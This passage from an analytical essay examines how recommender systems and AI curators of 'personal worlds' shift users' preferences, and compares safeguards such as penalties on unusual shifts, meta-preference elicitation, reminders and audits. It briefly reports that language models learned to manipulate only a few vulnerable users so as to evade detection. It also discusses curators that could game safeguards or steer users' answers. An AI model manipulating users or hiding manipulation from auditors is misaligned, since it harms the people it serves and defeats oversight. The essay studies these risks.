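before rescaling. This rule usually stretches one direction more than any other, and the person's taste gradually turns to point that way. Mathematicians call this direction the dominant eigenvector. The curator has to choose the probabilities so that it coincides with the person's original taste.

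It can do so only if the catalogue is rich enough. If westerns and thrillers both lay on the same side of Tom's taste, every film would pull him the same way. If they lay 60 degrees from his taste on opposite sides, the sine and cosine would swap values and his deviation would grow by about 5 percent per film. He would eventually rate one kind at about 0.87 and the other at about −0.87.

Once Tom's taste has settled on an item 30 degrees away, each repeat loses 0.13 points, or about 1,340 points over 10,000 items. Dean and Morgenstern prove that with a suitable mixture of items, the total loss very probably grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items, so showing ten times as many eventually adds only a fixed amount to the limit on the loss. The proof assumes that the person becomes less impressionable over time and that the curator knows their starting taste. In principle, the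 curator could work out the starting taste from ratings of a wide enough range of items, even though each item changes the person's taste. Dean and Morgenstern leave a practical method for noisy ratings to future work.

If the curator's estimate of Tom's starting taste were five degrees off, the mixture would hold him five degrees from where he began. That is a much better result than he got from the curator that always leaned five degrees away from his current taste, which eventually made him indifferent to what he had loved most. But Tom would rate every film in the mixture about 0.87, whereas if the curator kept showing him westerns, his ratings would rise towards 1. A curator that chose films to maximize his ratings would therefore abandon the mixture.

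The greater drawback is that the mixture entrenches Tom's original taste. Suppose a conversation with a friend turns his taste 20 degrees away from its starting point. The mixture pulls it back as it would after any other deviation, and after 15 films it is only about 10 degrees away. A personal world could avoid the need for a mixture by making films that matched Tom exactly, but its curator would still have to choose between his original and current tastes. Matching his original taste would undo what he learned from his friend, while matching his current taste would let the curator's own small errors accumulate.

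### Penalizing unusual changes

Another approach lets people's tastes change but penalizes the system when they change in unusual ways. Carroll and colleagues (2022) pick out two "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from these as warnings, without trying to define which changes are good. One safe shift is no change from the person's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if the person saw randomly chosen items, which stands in for life without a recommender.

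A user's distance from the safe preferences is the gap between how much they value the items they picked and how much someone with the safe preferences would have valued them. Tom, for example, now rates quiz shows at 0.996 but would have rated them at 0.1 by his original taste, so each one he picks adds about 0.9 to the distance. The penalized recommender is designed to raise the sum of three scores for the picked items, based on the user's current preferences, their first preferences, and the preferences they would have had if shown random items.

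The table shows the results for the long-horizon recommender in their simulation.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The users' own at the time (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The users' own at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by 30 percent. The combined score more than doubled, but the penalized system was trained on that score, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked. A designer who weighted each safe-shift score less than about 0.18 times as heavily as engagement would still prefer the unpenalized system. With a short-sighted recommender, the penalty raised both the combined score, from 9.69 to 12.90, and engagement, from 5.71 to 6.20.

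Companies can't observe their users' preferences directly, as researchers can in a simulation. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to infer preferences from what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how an untried recommender would change people. Companies could use this as a test before releasing a new system. The predictions ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the worst one, which had no penalty. Its predicted combined score was 7.17, and its true score was 3.36. The penalized recommender's predicted score was 15.15, close to its true score of 15.52.

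The simulation says little about homogenization, because all its users started with nearly the same preferences, and real users may change differently.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to the approach itself in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Some people welcome the changes a recommender makes to their tastes, and a comparison with people who see random items can't identify those people. The penalty would apply even if someone wanted to learn to love opera and succeeded. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static. The comparison would be even harder in a personal world, because life without the curator has no obvious baseline.

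### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin would instead ask people about their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences, like Frankfurt's second-order desires. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that could predict how a suggestion would change users could warn them beforehand and ask whether they were comfortable with the change, much as film classifications warn viewers about violence. It could also show users the tastes it has inferred from their behavior. Someone whose viewing suggested a love of 1970s musicals could then say whether that was true or they had just had an odd week.

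This would distinguish Tom, who had resolved to watch less television, from his sister, who had resolved to watch more. A mixture designed to hold tastes steady would treat them alike, although only Tom would want it.

A curator couldn't get these answers by watching what people do. As *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues, someone's clicks don't reveal whether they wish they clicked on other things, so a recommender that respected such wishes could hardly avoid asking about them. But asking also influences what people want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) studied a system that helped people specify what they wanted in their feeds. Participants often formed their preferences during the process, by adopting, editing or reacting against the system's suggestions. They sometimes answered questions they didn't care much about, which could lead a system to treat a passing thought as a firm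 wish. The paper recommends letting people mark answers as tentative and presenting suggestions as easy to revise.

The answers could also change over the years. Ashton and Franklin think that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they acknowledge that a recommender could change the meta-preferences first and then change the user's other preferences with the user's apparent permission. They don't know how easy this would be. Ann might say on her first day that she never wants applause to matter more to her than music, and withdraw the statement three years later. A curator that follows only her latest answer would then have her permission to change this, while one that always follows her first answer wouldn't let her change her mind.

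The wording of the question also matters. Ann would probably agree to a slightly easier sonata tonight, but she might refuse if told that four more years of such evenings would probably leave her bored by practice. Asking her about the long-term effect requires a reliable forecast, and someone other than the curator should probably ask, since the curator may score better if she agrees.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) combine several of these ideas in *Constructive Alignment*. Their system would try to improve a person's well-being only in ways that met five criteria. They also call these criteria meta-preferences, but here the word means limits on how a system may change people.

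| Criterion | Requirement | Result in Ann's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | A person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values don't stay in conflict | Her world does badly while she still wishes she cared about practice, and better once the wish fades |
| Reflective endorsement | The person approves at the end of how things went | Her world passes |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay within a set distance of a baseline | Depends on the baseline |
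| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect the person's preferences don't grow | Her world fails if overfilled halls mislead her about her popularity |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | A system unsure of what the person wants keeps their options open | Her world fails if the curator removes good teachers while unsure |

Reflective endorsement relies on final preferences that the curator may have formed. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require approval over a longer period. Epistemic integrity is more promising because it doesn't depend on Ann's contentment. It also covers a curator that misleads her by selecting true facts, since it measures errors in her beliefs rather than whether anyone lied.

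Bounded influence uses two limits. At each step t, Δ(t) is the distance between the preferences the person would be expected to have with the system and those they would be expected to have under the baseline. The limits are

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so Ann's preferences could move by the whole permitted amount in one day. The total limit B is too strict over a lifetime, because it counts a lasting change again at every step. If each step is a day and B is 100, a permanent difference of 0.01 reaches the limit in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. After that, any remaining difference breaks the rule, however much Ann values it.

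Kanwal and Tran present the criteria as one possible set and leave others to choose the distance measure, the baseline and the limits. They haven't tested the criteria on people or in simulation. They expect different baselines to suit different settings, such as a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system. They warn that a baseline of no intervention can be wrong for people whose existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

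### Controls and reminders

People can also protect themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who notice that a recommender is shifting their opinions and respond. A user who gradually clicks less returns to their original opinion. A user who responds more flexibly can keep clicking at a moderate rate while holding the shift below a limit they have chosen. Both results assume that the original opinion starts to return when the influence weakens. An occupant of an AI-run world could reduce its influence this way only by spending time outside it.

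Many platforms encourage people to cut down on their use, but a recommender can learn from the encouragement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. in the feeds of a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost stopped after one reminder had appeared. Luo, Yao and Zhang analysed 200,000 users, half of them from the group with the boost.

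Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Only 18 percent of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group, so the effect on people who saw one because of the campaign was much larger, an estimated 93 percent increase in late-night use. Eight weeks after the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher than the control group's.

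Luo and colleagues think the reminders retrained the recommender. In their explanation, the system had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them, and their response to the reminder supplied that information. Treated users' feeds then shifted towards celebrity entertainment and subjects popular with its fans. The share of games rose by about 4 percent of its previous level, while the share of books fell by 2.4 percent. Use of live streams, which this recommender didn't control, hardly changed. The researchers couldn't observe the system's internal updates, and they can't fully rule out that the celebrities simply made people like the platform more. They also didn't measure whether users slept less or felt worse.

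The campaign probably revealed tastes people already had, so it isn't evidence that the platform changed anyone's values. But it shows a problem with safeguards that operate through the system they are meant to restrain. If Ann's curator sent an old friend to remind her about practice, it might learn that she enjoys nostalgic visits and arrange more of them. An operator could prevent this by keeping her responses to safeguards out of the curator's training data.

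Another option is to let people choose their algorithm. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), 284 Americans chose lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 or $10 from ranked lists. Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk to work out which lotteries would suit them. One algorithm put those lotteries at the top. The other also favoured lotteries that cost the platform less. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds, knowing only that the two were different.

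With the platform's algorithm, participants chose lotteries worth $0.70 less on average. They adapted somewhat, picking the top item 21 percent of the time instead of 45 percent. Schleef then gave them a dollar they could spend to improve their chances of getting the algorithm they preferred for ten more rounds. On average, they put $0.14 towards the better algorithm.

This doesn't show that they undervalued it, because even the better algorithm wasn't worth its price in money. It is more worrying that people who had gained more from it didn't reliably pay more. Their gains, the time they had saved, their attitudes to risk and the order in which they had used the algorithms together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in what they paid. More information about the algorithms might have helped, and Schleef suggests testing this.

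These conditions were easier than an occupant's would be. Participants tried both algorithms within about twenty minutes, too little time for either to change what they wanted. Ann would be comparing a new curator with one that had for years shaped the tastes she would use to judge them both.

### Bringing in outsiders

Yampolskiy's proposal includes visits to other people's worlds and peer review by other conscious agents. Either could put Ann in contact with someone whose judgement her curator hadn't shaped. A cellist who played with her before she moved in might notice at once that she now avoids difficult music.

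The closest evidence on visits comes from experiments that changed whose views people saw online, and it suggests that brief contact may have little effect. Nyhan and colleagues detected no change in political attitudes in their Facebook experiment, and Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings made people only slightly warmer towards the other party. But reading a post is much less demanding than staying with someone who disagrees with you and wants to know why. Neither experiment measured whether people became more willing to reconsider their values, which would be the main purpose of a visit.

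The sleep reminders suggest another risk. If Ann spent a week with serious musicians and enjoyed the party at the end most, her curator might conclude that she needed more parties. Keeping the visit out of the curator's training data would prevent this, but it would also stop the world from adapting to values she really discovered there, which Yampolskiy wants it to do.

Peer reviewers would bring their own values. Conservatoire teachers might call Ann's new life a failure, while entertainers might call it a success. If the same kind of people reviewed everybody, they could push occupants towards whatever they approved of. Reviewers would also need to see much of Ann's private life. By then, they might be living in personal worlds themselves.

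Independent auditors could compare many occupants at once, which neither Ann nor her friends could do. They could randomly give some new arrivals the usual curator and others a version that doesn't learn from ratings, then survey everyone's values each year. If only the musicians with the usual curator came to prefer applause, its learning would be the likely cause, even if they were all happy. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the shift in opinions on X, the auditors would need about 1,100 people in each group if they compared only the final answers.

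They would need a different test for entrenchment. They could give both groups the same good argument against one of the groups' beliefs, or the same unfamiliar experience, and count how many people changed their minds. A lower count in the group with the usual curator would suggest that the curator was making people less open, although some might have rejected the argument for good reasons.

A curator might also manipulate only a few vulnerable occupants, as Williams and Carroll's language models learned to do. If 2 percent of occupants were victims, a random sample of 20 would have a 67 percent chance of including no victims. An auditor would need to examine about 150 occupants to bring that chance below 5 percent. Even an auditor who examined a victim might not recognize the manipulation, because the victim might sincerely welcome it.

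Outside researchers have run large experiments on social media, some with a platform's help and others through browser extensions. Outsiders might have no similar way to modify a personal world, in which case auditors would depend on its operator for access.

### Which safeguards help with which harm

A safeguard that prevents homogenization can worsen entrenchment, and the reverse is also possible.

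| Safeguard | Homogenization | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Holding tastes steady | Prevents it if the curator knows each person's starting taste | Makes it worse |
| Penalizing unusual changes | Reduces it, unless the baseline leads everyone the same way | Makes it worse if the penalty depends on first preferences |
| Asking people how they want to change | Reduces it if they want different things and the curator hasn't influenced their answers | Reduces it if people can revise their answers |
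| Reminders and a choice of algorithm | Untested in these experiments | Untested in these experiments |
| Visits and peer review | May make it worse by spreading the same outside values | May reduce it by exposing people to objections |
| Independent audits | Can detect it by comparing groups | Can detect it only by testing openness |

The clearest tradeoff is between holding occupants' tastes steady and arranging visits between worlds. If their tastes never changed, occupants would stay as different from one another as they were on arrival, but none would discover anything new. Frequent visits would give them more chances to change their minds, but might also spread the same fashions through every world.

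Combining the two would work only if the curator counteracted its own influence on Ann's taste but not other people's. A mixture that held Ann to her original taste would gradually undo any changes that came from her visits. To avoid this, an independent interviewer could ask her after each visit which changes she wanted to keep, and the curator could then use her updated taste as the new starting point. Someone other than the curator would also have to choose where she went, or the curator could steer her by choosing the people she met.
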